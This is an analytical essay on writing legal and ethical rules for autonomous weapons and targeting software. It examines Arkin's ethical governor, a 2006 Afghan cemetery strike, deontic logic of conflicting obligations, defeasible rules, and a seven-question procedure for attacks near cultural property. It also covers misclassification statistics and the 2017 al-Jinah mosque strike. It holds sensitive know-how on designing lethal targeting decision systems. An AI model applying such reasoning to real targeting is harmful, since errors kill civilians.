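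In an interview with Weng on the website Robohub, Arkin said that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases." This is reasonable for a rule such as the ban on killing prisoners, but it fits the protection of cultural property badly, because that protection depends heavily on what the enemy is doing there and what else the attacker could do. Arkin and colleagues wrote that their constraints were only a proof of concept and might not capture everything a battlefield requires. They also wanted whoever writes or translates such a rule to take responsibility for it. By that standard, the person who turned "do not attack cultural property" into "do not attack anyone near it" would be responsible for the change.

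### Objections to the design

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that comparing Arkin's governor to a steam engine's is dangerously misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a steady speed, so he has no reason to interfere with its governor. An army may want to fire when the governor would block the shot. Matthias thinks this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. That seems too strong, since the officers who wanted to bomb the funeral obeyed a restriction they disliked, though they had superiors who enforced it. Requiring two people for any rule change makes tampering harder but doesn't reduce anyone's desire to do it.

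Matthias also objects that the design confuses laws, the rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. The confusion isn't total, because the governor records whether a rule comes from the law or from the rules of engagement. But in the cemetery case the record was probably wrong, and the governor would have blocked the attack whatever origin was recorded. Matthias also warns that such experiments could end up regulating ethical questions on the battlefield without public scrutiny. The cultural rule is a small example, because its programmers decided what counts as a landmark, which governments still disagree about.

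Arkin's later work separates law from ethics more clearly. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a score with a number for legal compliance, where 0 means the proposed use is illegal and 1 means it meets the legal minimum. The score can also include a letter for abilities that go beyond the law, such as acting honourably or further reducing civilian harm. They reuse the convoy scenario as an example, but not the cemetery. Their scheme would suit the cemetery better than the original rule did, because a drone could get credit for sparing mourners without anyone claiming that the law protected them.

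Other critics doubt that a machine can tell fighters from civilians. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that the Georgia Tech team assumed accurate identification was possible and supplied the necessary information in each scenario. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* replies that what sensors can do is a question for research, and that some tasks, such as finding a red cross on a roof, are easy. Identifying the people at a funeral is difficult. The simulated drone was given the information that the group was a muster of enemy soldiers, but the real one sent back a grainy picture of men in rows, any of whom might have been a civilian mourner.

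The same article gives more weight to the objection that nobody can write a rule for every contingency. It accepts that this limits where robots like Arkin's could be used, and proposes adding systems that learn moral habits from examples. Arkin replies that a learned system cannot give a justification that people can inspect, and that its operators cannot reliably predict what it will do. The cemetery case supports his point about inspection, although it does so by exposing an error in his own software. The programmers had foreseen the case and still wrote too broad a rule, but because they wrote it down, anyone can find the mistake in a single line.

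### Erring on the side of not firing

The best defence of the broad rule is that a robot should hold fire when in doubt. Arkin and colleagues suggest leaving out the option to override a prohibition, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing." Unlike a soldier, who may be killed if he hesitates, a robot has no life to protect and can wait. In a survey by the Georgia Tech group, which Arkin summarizes, 66 percent of participants also wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The sample was not representative, since the typical participant was a man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots.

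This defence works fairly well for the governor. An army may decide that its robots should never fire near a cultural site, just as its commanders may write rules of engagement that are stricter than the law. It would have to pass up some lawful targets, and soldiers might die because of that, but it would also avoid some terrible mistakes. The army should then record the rule as its own policy so that commanders know they can change it.

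The defence is much weaker for the advisor. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* describes software that would give human soldiers morally relevant information as an alternative to replacing them with robots. That information has to be correct. If an advisor wrongly tells a commander that the law forbids a strike, he has no reason to ask whether he could lift the restriction, or to weigh the funeral against the danger the men pose. If he later learns that the warning was wrong, he may not believe the next one, even if it is a correct warning about a hospital.

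## Can a system hold both "fire" and "do not fire"?

The Georgia Tech advisor gave its user both an obligation to fire and a prohibition on firing. A program can easily store both as text, but a problem arises when a person or another program draws conclusions from them. In the standard logic of obligation, the pair makes everything obligatory. Logicians have several ways to prevent this, which give different answers in the cemetery case. But two rules conflict only if both are binding, and it is far from clear that anyone had a duty to fire.

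### Where a duty to fire could come from

Most of the law of armed conflict consists of limits on attacks, and an army that never attacks complies with all of them. Other rules require action. The parties must collect the wounded, an occupying army must try to keep public order, and commanders must stop their own troops from committing war crimes, which General Strugar failed to do at Dubrovnik. In an extreme case, a commander might have to use force to carry out one of these duties, but none of them requires him to attack enemy fighters simply because they are enemy fighters.

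The duty to prevent genocide, which comes from a separate treaty, is a better candidate for a legal duty to use force. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that states must use all means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide. It added that they may act only within the limits of international law, so even this duty could not make an illegal strike lawful.

National law can add duties. Under article 99 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, a service member facing the enemy commits a crime if he wilfully fails to do his utmost to engage enemy troops when he has a duty to engage them. The article does not create that duty, which usually comes from an order. It also punishes anyone who fails to give all practicable help to friendly troops in battle. The standing US rules of engagement of 2005 gave unit commanders both a right and an obligation to defend their units.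 An American commander whose patrol is under fire may therefore have a duty to shoot back even without a specific order.

Nobody at the cemetery was under fire, so only an order could have created a duty to attack the men, and none of the news reports mentions one. The officers who wanted to strike complained that they lacked authorization. The software's obligation to attack came from the mission the researchers wrote for it. Arkin and colleagues use the rules of engagement to define where and when a robot "must exercise lethal force", but real rules of engagement mostly set out when troops may use it.

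Their design suggests that they meant something weaker than an obligation. A single operator can cancel the robot's permission to fire immediately, without first reading an explanation, whereas overriding a prohibition takes two people. They call this permission the robot's "obligated right to fire", but it looks much more like a right than an obligation.

A duty to defend people is harder to dismiss. Suppose the men had set up a mortar among the graves and begun shelling a patrol. The patrol's commander would have had a duty to stop them. But the mortar would also have weakened the case for holding fire, since the ground it stood on could have become a military objective.

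Suppose instead that the crew had learned that the men would go from the funeral to massacre a village. The law of armed conflict would not have obliged the crew to attack them. But the coalition had taken on the job of protecting Afghans, and a role can bring duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of lifeguards, who must save swimmers when most other people need not. The crew's duty would have been moral, perhaps backed by orders, and the legal limits on the strike would have stayed the same.

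### Orders that do not bind

An order can create a duty only if it is lawful. Arkin and colleagues ask whether a robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". Much of the law on human soldiers' obedience to orders is about excuses, like the one in the Irish statute on cultural property. Arkin and colleagues cite a similar American defence and a stricter account of the Nuremberg trials, under which a soldier was excused only if he believed the act was permissible and the only morally reasonable thing he could do.

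An excuse protects the soldier from punishment but does not make the order binding. If the law prohibited the strike on the cemetery, the soldier had no obligation to fire, and software that displayed such an obligation was wrong.

Few commanders write orders that are unlawful on their face. An order to engage enemy musters in the kill zone is lawful in general but has some unlawful applications, so a sensible reader would add the words "where the law allows". The order would then not apply to a muster that the law protected, so the order and the law would not conflict.

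### Why the pair breaks the standard logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Logicians write O(f) for "it is obligatory to fire" and O(not-f) for "it is obligatory not to fire", which means the same as "it is forbidden to fire". The best-known system, standard deontic logic, grew out of one that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains, it includes these principles:

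- No conflicts: if O(p), then it is not the case that O(not-p).
- Aggregation: if O(p) and O(q), then O(p and q).
- Inheritance: if p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q).

Both principles look harmless. A sentry who must guard the gate and must stay awake must do both, and a gunner who must fire two missiles must fire at least one.

Now apply these principles to the advisor's two messages. By the no-conflicts principle, O(f) implies that O(not-f) is false, yet O(not-f) is the other message. This is a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything at all follows from a contradiction. A programmer might try deleting the no-conflicts principle, but that does not help. In the following proof, v means "the crew bombs the nearest village":

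| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(f) | The order |
| 2 | O(not-f) | The prohibition |
| 3 | O(f and not-f) | Aggregation, from steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | (f and not-f) implies v | In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies everything |
| 5 | O(v) | Inheritance, from steps 3 and 4 |

The crew must therefore bomb the village. Since v could be any statement, the same steps also prove that the crew must not bomb it. Logicians call this deontic explosion.

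A possible world is one way things could go. It is acceptable if everyone in it does what he ought to do, and an act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world. No world contains both firing and not firing, so if both are obligatory, no world is acceptable. Any statement is then true of all acceptable worlds, because there are none.

Neither Georgia Tech program would derive arbitrary conclusions from contradictory rules, because neither reasons by logical deduction. The advisor displays sentences, and the governor tests conditions in a fixed order. The danger arises in a system that does deduce conclusions from its rules.

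The rules behind the messages need not contradict each other directly. "Engage the muster" and "leave the graves unharmed" clash only if the crew cannot do both. If the crew must spare the graves, and can spare them only by not firing, then it must not fire. This reasoning fails if the crew has a smaller weapon or time to wait, or if there is a gap between the men and the graves.

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. The borrower should wait to return it until the friend is no longer dangerous. Likewise, a crew with orders to destroy the group but no deadline could have followed the men to the road. In July 2006, however, that would have meant losing the target.

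The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The crew's rules pass this test because there is a possible world where fighters never gather in graveyards. But this doesn't help the crew decide what to do when fighters are in one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about defence lawyers, who must keep their clients' secrets and be candid with the court. Those duties would be compatible in a world without perjury, but they can conflict in the actual world.

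### Ranking the rules

The simplest fix is to let every prohibition outrank every obligation, as the governor's order of checks does. The crew would then hold fire at the cemetery, no matter where the prohibition came from or how strong the reason to attack was.

The result of such a ranking can depend on the wording of the rules. In standard deontic logic, "it is obligatory to fire" and "it is forbidden not to fire" are equivalent. If a planner rewrote the order as "never let an enemy muster escape", the obligation would become a prohibition, and the ranking would not resolve a conflict between two prohibitions. The designers could reply that only bans on acting get priority, not bans on failing to act. That is a defensible moral view, but they would have to argue for it.

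The British philosopher W. D. Ross objected to fixed rankings of moral rules in 1930. Preventing harm often matters more than keeping a promise, but not if the harm is mild and the promise very important. Similarly, a ban on firing near graves deserves priority over an order to attack men who pose no immediate threat, but perhaps not over the duty to rescue a patrol.

Lawyers rank rules more flexibly. A higher law overrides a lower one, a specific rule overrides a general one, and a later rule overrides an earlier one from the same authority. If the law of armed conflict bans the strike, it overrides any order to fire. If both rules come from the rules of engagement, the ban on attacks in cemeteries may seem to win because it is more specific.

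"Do not attack anyone in a cemetery" is not strictly more specific than "engage musters." A more specific rule covers only some of the cases the other rule covers, as "do not attack musters in cemeteries" would. These two rules overlap, because a lone fighter can hide in a cemetery and a muster can form in a field. A better argument for following the ban is that it would have almost no purpose if it gave way to every order to attack, since troops rarely fire into cemeteries without orders.

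These principles can also conflict. Suppose a general has banned all attacks in cemeteries, and a colonel later orders an attack on this particular group. The order is later and more specific, but the ban comes from a higher authority. The ban should normally win, unless the general allowed his colonels to make exceptions. Software cannot work this out from the text of the two rules, so the planners would have to record who may change which rules.

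### Rules that hold until something defeats them

A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule or a stated exception defeats it. Thomason's *Reasons as Defaults* reviews the philosopher John Horty's 2012 book of the same name, which uses such rules to explain how reasons support conclusions. Horty builds on the default logic of the computer scientist Raymond Reiter, in which a default is a rule of the form "if A, normally conclude B". A reasoner applies as many defaults as he can without contradicting himself, and each set of conclusions he can reach this way is called an extension.

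Reiter's standard example is about President Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. By one default, Quakers are pacifists, and by another, Republicans are not. There are therefore two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't. The cemetery case has the same structure:

- Facts: the men are an enemy muster, and they are in a cemetery.
- Default A: if there is an enemy muster, fire.
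- Default B: if the target is in a cemetery, do not fire.

One extension contains "fire" and the other contains "do not fire". Horty describes two ways to get obligations from them. On the credulous approach, an act is obligatory if at least one extension supports it. O(f) and O(not-f) then both hold, but because they come from separate extensions, they don't combine into an obligation to both fire and not fire. On the sceptical approach, an act is obligatory only if every extension supports it, so the crew has no obligation to fire or to hold fire. A robot that may fire only when obliged to would hold fire, but a person might take the absence of a prohibition as permission.

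If the planners rank default B above default A, only one extension remains, and the crew must hold fire. Default A stays in the program and applies again as soon as the men leave the cemetery. The planners can also add a rule that defeats default B when someone is firing a mortar from among the graves, although writing a full set of exceptions takes much more work.

Thomason warns that in such a system, someone who refuses to rely on weak defaults may have to accept conclusions that a less sceptical person would reject. Suppose the only evidence of a cemetery is an old map, and the system is programmed to ignore doubtful information. Default B then doesn't apply, so nothing defeats default A, and the system concludes that the crew must fire. If it had accepted the map as evidence, it would have concluded that the crew must hold fire.

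*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes software that can lock a gun and that follows a defeasible prohibition. The program forbids a shot that would stop a person from pursuing his goals, unless it can prove an exception under the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine permits some acts with foreseen bad effects if the agent intends only the good effects, does not use the bad ones as a means, achieves enough net good and cannot avoid the act. In separate simulations, the program proved in less than a second that it must lock a mass shooter's gun, and in three seconds that it must let the police shoot the attacker.

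The burden of proof matters because missing information leaves the prohibition in force. At the cemetery, the crew could have shown that damaging headstones was neither the aim of the strike nor a means to that aim. But the program would also need a figure for the net good, and it could hardly prove that the strike was unavoidable, because the men were not attacking anyone.

### Keeping both obligations

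Other logicians want to record a conflict without resolving it, so they block one of the steps that lead to explosion. Bas van Fraassen proposed restricting aggregation so that, as van der Torre and Tan explain, two obligations combine only if it is logically possible to fulfil both. The crew's duties to follow the group and to stay in radio contact can therefore combine, but O(f) and O(not-f) cannot, so step 3 of the proof fails.

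The program can still derive the obligation to bomb the village in another way. If the crew fires, the statement "the crew fires or bombs the village" is true, so by inheritance O(f) implies O(f or v). The crew can make this statement true without firing, so van Fraassen's rule allows the program to combine O(f or v) with O(not-f). The crew can satisfy both only by bombing the village, so O(v) follows. Van der Torre and Tan discuss this kind of problem as van Fraassen's paradox. One solution is to combine only the original orders and draw weaker conclusions such as "f or v" afterwards.

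Lou Goble restricts inheritance instead. In some of his systems, the consequences of an obligatory act are obligatory only if the act is also permitted. Firing is not permitted while O(not-f) holds, so O(f) has no further consequences. A third group of logicians gives up the principle that a contradiction implies everything, which requires changing how "not" works.

All of these changes can also block useful conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has made two incompatible promises about meeting a friend, Jones. He must also visit Tom and, if he does, give him a letter. He should be able to conclude that he must give Tom the letter, which has nothing to do with Jones. But he can't if the logic drops aggregation, weakens inheritance or changes "not" in these ways. Newer "adaptive" logics avoid this by suspending the standard principles only for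 the obligations that conflict.

In the cemetery case, all these systems would keep both O(f) and O(not-f) without adding an order to bomb anyone. This would help in checking a mission's rules before take-off, because the software could flag the conflict and go on to check the rest. But a crew already watching the funeral would learn only what the advisor had already displayed.

### If you fire, limit the damage

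Some duties matter most when someone breaks another duty. If the ban on firing into the cemetery is valid but the crew fires anyway, it should still use a small weapon and aim away from the tombs. The law requires such precautions in every attack, but here they are also the next best option after obeying the ban.

Standard deontic logic handles this badly, as James Forrester showed in 1984 with the puzzle of the gentle murder. If a man is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. But killing her gently implies killing her, so by inheritance he ought to kill her. Likewise, firing a small missile carefully implies firing. A program that derived an obligation to fire carefully from the crew's decision to break the ban would also derive O(f), and might then report an obligation to fire that existed only because the crew was about to do something forbidden.

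Many logicians therefore treat "if you fire, limit the damage" as a special kind of conditional obligation. On one account, it means that among the possible worlds where the crew fires, the best are those where it limits the damage. The best worlds overall are still those where it does not fire, so the conditional duty does not weaken the ban.

A plausible rule is that the crew has the second duty outright only once its condition is settled. Before the launch, the crew's duty is not to fire. Once the missile is in the air, nobody can undo the launch, and the crew must steer it to where it will do the least harm. If the decision to fire were enough to trigger the second duty, people could create obligations for themselves simply by planning to do wrong.

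The Georgia Tech design for overrides is a partial solution. The robot keeps warning the operator about the constraints he is violating and makes him pull the trigger twice, and the system reports the override to higher authorities and legal counsel. The design would be better if an override also started the governor's search for the least harmful weapon and position, which normally runs only when no prohibition applies.

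Duties to repair damage also arise when someone breaks a rule. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that the Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to replace the manuscripts and books lost when the library of Louvain burned. In 2009 a claims commission ordered Ethiopia to pay Eritrea $50,000 because Ethiopian troops had wilfully damaged an ancient monument.

### What a defeated duty leaves behind

A person may owe amends even after doing the right thing. Ross distinguished prima facie duties, which a weightier duty can defeat, from what a person ought to do all things considered. If I promise to meet you for lunch and my child starts choking, I must take the child to hospital. I do nothing wrong by missing lunch, but Ross thought that someone who breaks a promise for a good reason should still make it up to the other person in some way.

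Bernard Williams and Marcus thought that in some conflicts neither duty defeats the other. They argued from the feelings that remain after the choice, which philosophers call moral residue. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. Whichever he chose, guilt would be appropriate. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, he would have done wrong either way, so both duties still applied.

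Opponents reply that the argument confuses guilt with regret. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain she causes, but she has not done wrong. It is also doubtful that guilt always implies wrongdoing. A careful driver who kills a boy on a sledge he could not have seen coming may well feel guilty, and we would think it strange if he felt nothing. These replies to the argument from feelings seem right to me, but they do not prove that every conflict has an answer.

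The hardest case for opponents of moral dilemmas is one in which the same principle supports both options. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and will kill both if she refuses. Ranking the rules cannot settle her choice, because the same rule protects both children. Opponents say that her duty is to save one child or the other, so she does no wrong whichever she saves. Those who believe dilemmas exist find this hard to accept when every option is so terrible.

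The Georgia Tech paper has a similar idea about residue. Arkin and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thinks a commander may override the rights that the laws of war protect only in the face of an imminent catastrophe. Even then, Walzer writes, the rights "are still standing at the very moment they are overridden", and the commander must accept the guilt. Arkin and colleagues would leave such a decision to humans. The escape of 190 fighters was a military setback well short of the kind of catastrophe Walzer has in mind.

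On Ross's view, a report to a human should give one conclusion where it can, and also list the overridden duty and anything still owed because of it, such as repairs to the graves. On the view of Williams and Marcus, a single conclusion would be false in a real dilemma, and the report should list both duties as still binding. On either view, the software should keep both rules in the report.

The software also has to distinguish a dilemma from its own inability to rank the two duties. Even if it cannot determine which duty is stronger, one of them may still be, so it should report only that its rules do not settle the matter.

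### Bad rules and real dilemmas

Whether the cemetery case is a dilemma depends on which version of it we take:

| Version | Kind of conflict |
|---|---|
| The law bans the strike and an order requires it | None, because the order does not bind |
| The same command orders attacks on musters and bans attacks in cemeteries | Badly written rules |
| An order requires a lawful strike, and only respect for the funeral counts against it | A moral reason against a lawful order, which a commander can weigh and settle |
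| Fighters are shelling a patrol from among the graves | Very little, because the fighting removes most of the prohibition |
| Fighters resting in a historic shrine are about to massacre a village, and only a bomb that destroys the shrine can stop them | Probably a clash between law and morality |
| Fighters about to massacre a village are standing among civilian mourners | Possibly a real dilemma |

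If we assume that both rules came from the command, the conflict in the software's version of the case comes from badly written rules. The command created it, much as a person does by knowingly making two incompatible promises. Philosophers disagree about whether such self-made conflicts are real dilemmas, but the command, unlike the promiser, can change its own rules. Adding "except in cemeteries" would have removed the obligation to fire. Until someone adds it, the crew should hold fire and ask, because a superior can still order the attack later but a strike can't be undone.

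In the shrine case, rewriting an order would not help, because the prohibition comes from the law. Many people would think the villagers' lives matter more than the building, so the moral answer may be fairly clear even if the law forbids bombing the shrine. The commander would have to answer either for breaking the law or to the villagers for holding back.

The case with the mourners is harder because civilians will die either way, so the duty to protect them is a reason both to fire and to hold fire. If killing is worse than failing to save, the crew should hold fire when the numbers are about equal. It is much less clear what the crew should do if the strike would kill five mourners and save 400 villagers. The law might permit that strike, since the expected harm would not obviously be excessive, but the families of the five would still have a claim on whoever ordered it.

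## How can the law's exceptions be written as rules for a machine?

A defeasible rule can protect a shrine unless an exception applies, but somebody has to write the exceptions in a form software can use. A few are easy to write, such as the rank an officer needs to approve an attack. Others depend on words like "feasible" and "excessive", which no sensor can measure. The Georgia Tech programmers left the exceptions out, so their governor blocked some attacks that the law allows. A better program would include them and show users which answers came from data and which they had to supply.

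### Seven questions

The procedure in this table is the author's illustration, not the practice of any army. It uses the conditions of the 1999 Second Protocol, so the United States and other states that are not party to the Protocol would have to adopt some of the steps as policy.

| Question | What follows | What a program can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the place? | The answer determines how strict the later conditions are | Whether a list or map includes it | Whether an unlisted place has great cultural importance |
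| 2. Is the attack directed at the people or at the place? | People: if they are lawful targets, go to 5. Place: go to 3 | Whether the weapon would work by bringing the building down | What the attacker is aiming at, and who the people are |
| 3. Is the place a military objective? | If not, forbidden | How old the latest report of enemy use is | Whether the legal test is met |
| 4. Is there a feasible alternative? | If so, forbidden | Which other weapons, routes and units are available | Whether any of them would work well enough |
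| 5. Who may decide? | If the user may not, refer to a higher commander | The user's rank and any restriction in his orders | Whether there is time to ask |
| 6. Is a warning possible? | If so, no attack before the warning | Whether anyone has given one, and when | Whether circumstances permit one |
| 7. Would the incidental harm be excessive? | If so, forbidden. If not, permitted on stated conditions | The expected blast and damage | Whether the gain justifies the harm |

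The question about alternatives applies only to cultural property, so the user skips it if the enemy is firing from an ordinary barn. The question about warnings applies more widely, because the general law also requires a warning before attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one.

When the program answers "permitted", it should always list the conditions, because an attack in or on such a place is lawful only with a certain weapon, from a certain direction and while certain facts last. The question of authority comes after the questions about the target because no general can authorize an illegal attack. If the user lacks authority, the program should still work through the remaining questions so that the higher commander receives a complete case.

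The fourth possible output is "not enough known". The Georgia Tech governor had no such output because it treated every statement as either true or false. Such a program has to record an unlisted shrine as "not a shrine". Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption, which means that anything missing from the database is taken to be false. The assumption works for a list of an army's own tanks, which the army can keep complete, but it is dangerous for another country's heritage. The program therefore needs a third value, "unknown", which can never satisfy an exception. If nobody knows whether the enemy is using a fort, the program may not treat the fort as a military objective.

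The program can sometimes continue when a fact is unknown. It can try each possible answer, and if they all lead to the same output, the missing fact does not matter. If the outputs differ, the program should name the missing fact so that the crew knows what to look for.

### The funeral, the minaret and the museum

The procedure gives these results:

| Case | Output |
|---|---|
| Funeral, judged from the photograph alone | Not enough known |
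| Funeral, with good evidence that nearly all the men are fighters | Refer to a higher commander if the rules of engagement ban the strike, otherwise permitted on stated conditions |
| Sniper in a historic minaret, attacked with a rifle | Permitted on stated conditions |
| Sniper in a historic minaret, attacked by bombing the minaret | Forbidden if there is an alternative, otherwise refer to the battalion commander |
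| Weapons in a museum under enhanced protection, attacked by bombing the museum | Forbidden if there is another way to end the use, otherwise refer to the highest operational level of command |

The funeral case is difficult because it is unknown how many of the men were civilians, not because of the cemetery's legal status. The program can run the procedure twice, once treating the cemetery as cultural property and once as an ordinary civilian object. Because the men are the target, the cemetery's status affects only how much the broken headstones count when the program assesses whether the damage is excessive, and a few recent headstones would not be excessive damage either way.

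The officers knew more than the photograph shows. NBC's sources described a ban on attacking cemeteries. If the officers had good grounds to think that nearly all the men were fighters, that ban would have been the next obstacle, and the crew would have referred the case to whoever could lift it. The referral should have included the conditions for a lawful strike, such as using small missiles, checking for new arrivals just before launch and keeping the blast away from any houses.

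For the sniper, the rule depends on the weapon, because a marksman attacks a person, while a bomb that brings down the minaret attacks the minaret. Planners who want to use the bomb must first ask whether the soldiers could use smoke, take another street or wait for a marksman. If nothing else would work, a battalion commander should decide, or a lieutenant if he is under fire and has no time to ask. The program can check the lieutenant's rank, but he must judge for himself whether his men can hold out for ten minutes, and the program must record his reason. Permission from either officer ends when the sniper leaves.

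The museum has the strictest rules, but a program can help more with it than with the minaret. The list of sites under enhanced protection is public, so the program can look up the museum's status. Each report of weapons in the building can carry an expiry date, since a three-week-old sighting is weak evidence of what is there now. The hard question is whether bombing is the only feasible way to end the museum's military use. It seldom will be, because stored weapons are not firing at anyone and the attacker can watch the roads and destroy the trucks that come to collect them. If bombing is the only way, the attacker must first warn the enemy and allow reasonable time to move the weapons. The last question also needs special care, because a damage estimate based only on the bomb would leave out the exploding ammunition, which could do far more damage.

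A planner could try to avoid the strict questions by describing the weapons as the target and the museum as incidental damage. The program would be easy to cheat if it accepted that description, so it should treat the museum as the object of attack whenever the plan is to destroy the weapons by burning the museum or collapsing it onto them.

### How sure is 95 percent?

Suppose software classifies each of the 190 men at the funeral as a fighter with 95 percent confidence, and that this confidence is accurate. The expected number of mistakes is 190 × 0.05, or 9.5. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of none is 0.95<sup>190</sup>, which is about 0.006 percent, or one in 17,000. Even a 50 percent chance of no mistakes would require more than 99.6 percent confidence in each classification.

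This does not make the strike illegal, but the planner should include the figure of nine or ten civilians when he assesses incidental harm. If his two missiles would kill only 20 of the men, he should expect to kill about one civilian, with about a 36 percent chance of killing none. A program that rounds 95 percent up to "fighter" for every man counts zero civilians.

The calculation also assumes that the software judges each man separately. At a funeral seen from the air, much of the evidence that one man is a fighter is that he is standing with the others. If the crew is wrong about the group, it is wrong about nearly everyone in it. These are two very different ways of being 95 percent sure:

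| | Expected mistakes | Chance of no mistakes | Chance that all 190 are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 separate judgements | 9.5 | 0.006% | Practically none |
| One judgement about the whole group | 9.5 | 95% | 5% |

The average is the same in both rows, but a commander would want to know which row applied to him. With separate judgements, he should expect a few civilian deaths. With a single judgement, he will probably kill no civilians but has a one in twenty chance of bombing a village's mourners.

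A funeral also makes identification harder by attracting relatives and neighbours who would normally keep away from fighters, and by making the fighters behave like everyone else. Suppose, using invented figures, that 160 of the men were fighters and 30 were relatives. In ordinary conditions, software might recognise 95 percent of the fighters and mistake 5 percent of the civilians for fighters. It would then label about 154 men as fighters and be wrong about one or two of them. If it still recognised 95 percent of the fighters at the funeral but mistook 60 percent of the civilians for fighters, because they were standing in the same rows in the same clothes, it would label 170 men as fighters, including 18 civilians. Accuracy measured on a road or at a checkpoint may therefore not hold at a funeral.

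The Georgia Tech software received only one statement about the group, that it was a muster. That statement could be true even with 30 relatives present, since the group would still be a gathering of Taliban fighters, but it doesn't include the number of civilians. A better record would give a range, such as 5 to 40 civilians, and the evidence for it.

### Where the data on sites come from

The procedure also depends on its map of protected sites. American planners rely on no-strike lists. According to The Defence Horizon Journal, the regional commands manage these lists using two large databases from the Defense Intelligence Agency. One database has more than 150 categories of site that merit protection, from theatres to prisoner-of-war camps. An instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) includes steps for nominating a site, verifying it and changing its status, so planners are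 supposed to keep the lists up to date.

People outside the military hold much of the knowledge about cultural sites. George Washington University worked with the State Department to identify sites in Iraq before the 2003 invasion, and Oberlin College helped NATO planners during the 2011 Libyan campaign. But the article describes these arrangements as nearly ad hoc and says that planners often brought in the outside experts at the last minute. Under the official process, outside experts are supposed to enter sites through a restricted computer system or send the information to a command's no-strike coordinator, but a curator in a besieged town is unlikely to know who the coordinator is.

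Even a recorded site can be mapped incorrectly. The Defence Horizon Journal attributes NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade to an old map. A single pair of coordinates also describes a large site poorly. The Wadi al-Salam cemetery in Najaf covers several square kilometres, so a program that stored only its centre would place a tomb near the edge outside the cemetery.

Governments could help by giving other armies a register of the cultural property in their own country, but some have no usable register, and a civil war can leave nobody in a position to send one. They can also mark sites with the blue and white shield of the 1954 Convention, but most cultural property doesn't have to be marked. A government may leave a museum unmarked if it fears the enemy would use the shield to choose what to destroy. A drone's camera may also fail to pick up a small shield on a wall.

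For these reasons, a match on a list is good evidence that a place is protected, but a missing entry is only weak evidence that it isn't. A program should report how well the list covers the area as well as whether it found an entry.

### The mosque at al-Jinah

On the evening of 16 March 2017, US aircraft bombed a building near the village of al-Jinah in northern Syria. The Pentagon said that al Qaeda members had been meeting there, about 40 feet (12 metres) from a mosque. For days it denied hitting a mosque or killing civilians. In May, two defence officials told CNN (2017) that a military investigation had found the building was part of a mosque complex.

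The investigating officer, Brigadier General Paul Bontrager, briefed reporters in June, and Airwars (2017), a group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, published the transcript. Bontrager said F-15 jets had dropped ten bombs on the building and a drone had fired two missiles at a target that came out of it. He estimated that the strike killed about two dozen men at an al Qaeda meeting. He thought it had also injured or killed one civilian, a smaller person whom the officer in charge of the strike had known about beforehand. He concluded that the strike was legal and found no negligence.

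His account of the no-strike list is more critical. The complex had a small old mosque beside two connected buildings that he said were still under construction, a future mosque and what he took to be a religious school. None of the three was on the list. The old mosque should have been, but the rules did not require analysts to list the other two because they were unfinished. Some of the intelligence team had realised that the site was religious, but nobody told the officer who approved the strike. People had also handed over their duties during the operation without passing on everything they knew. Bontrager's team recommended protecting buildings under construction according to their intended use.

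US officials had earlier claimed that they deliberately avoided the old mosque, but according to Bontrager, the officer who approved the strike did not know that it was a mosque. Oakford (2017) noticed this contradiction.

Witnesses gave a very different account in Human Rights Watch's *Attack on the Omar Ibn al-Khatab Mosque*. The group interviewed 14 people by phone, including four who had been in the mosque. Those four said about 300 people had come for a weekly religious lecture, which had just ended. The larger building was already used as a mosque. It had carpets, a prayer niche and loudspeakers on the roof, but no dome or minaret that a drone could have seen. The bombs destroyed the part with the kitchen, the washing room and the imam's flat. Rescuers said they recovered 38 bodies, and they published 28 names. The dead included five children. Forensic Architecture's *Airstrikes on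 the al-Jinah Mosque* (2017) reconstructed the attack and also put the number inside at close to 300.

The independent account is more convincing about who died. Bontrager's team spoke to nobody on the ground except the unit that carried out the strike, and it published none of the intelligence behind its conclusion. Its finding of one civilian casualty is also hard to reconcile with the deaths of five children. But the witnesses lived where armed groups operated and may not have wanted to talk about them, so members of one could have been there. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that any were. It argued that the strike may well have been disproportionate even if fighters were present, and that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions.

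A correct entry on the list might not have stopped the attack. Bontrager said that listing a building only means a more senior officer must approve a strike on it. If militants are using the site, he said, "it is not a difficult process to seek authority". But knowing that the building was a mosque should have changed what the planners checked. The bombs fell at about 6:55 p.m., and the night prayer was due at 7:09. A Pentagon spokesman said surveillance had shown that evening prayers were over, but many worshippers stay between the sunset and night prayers.

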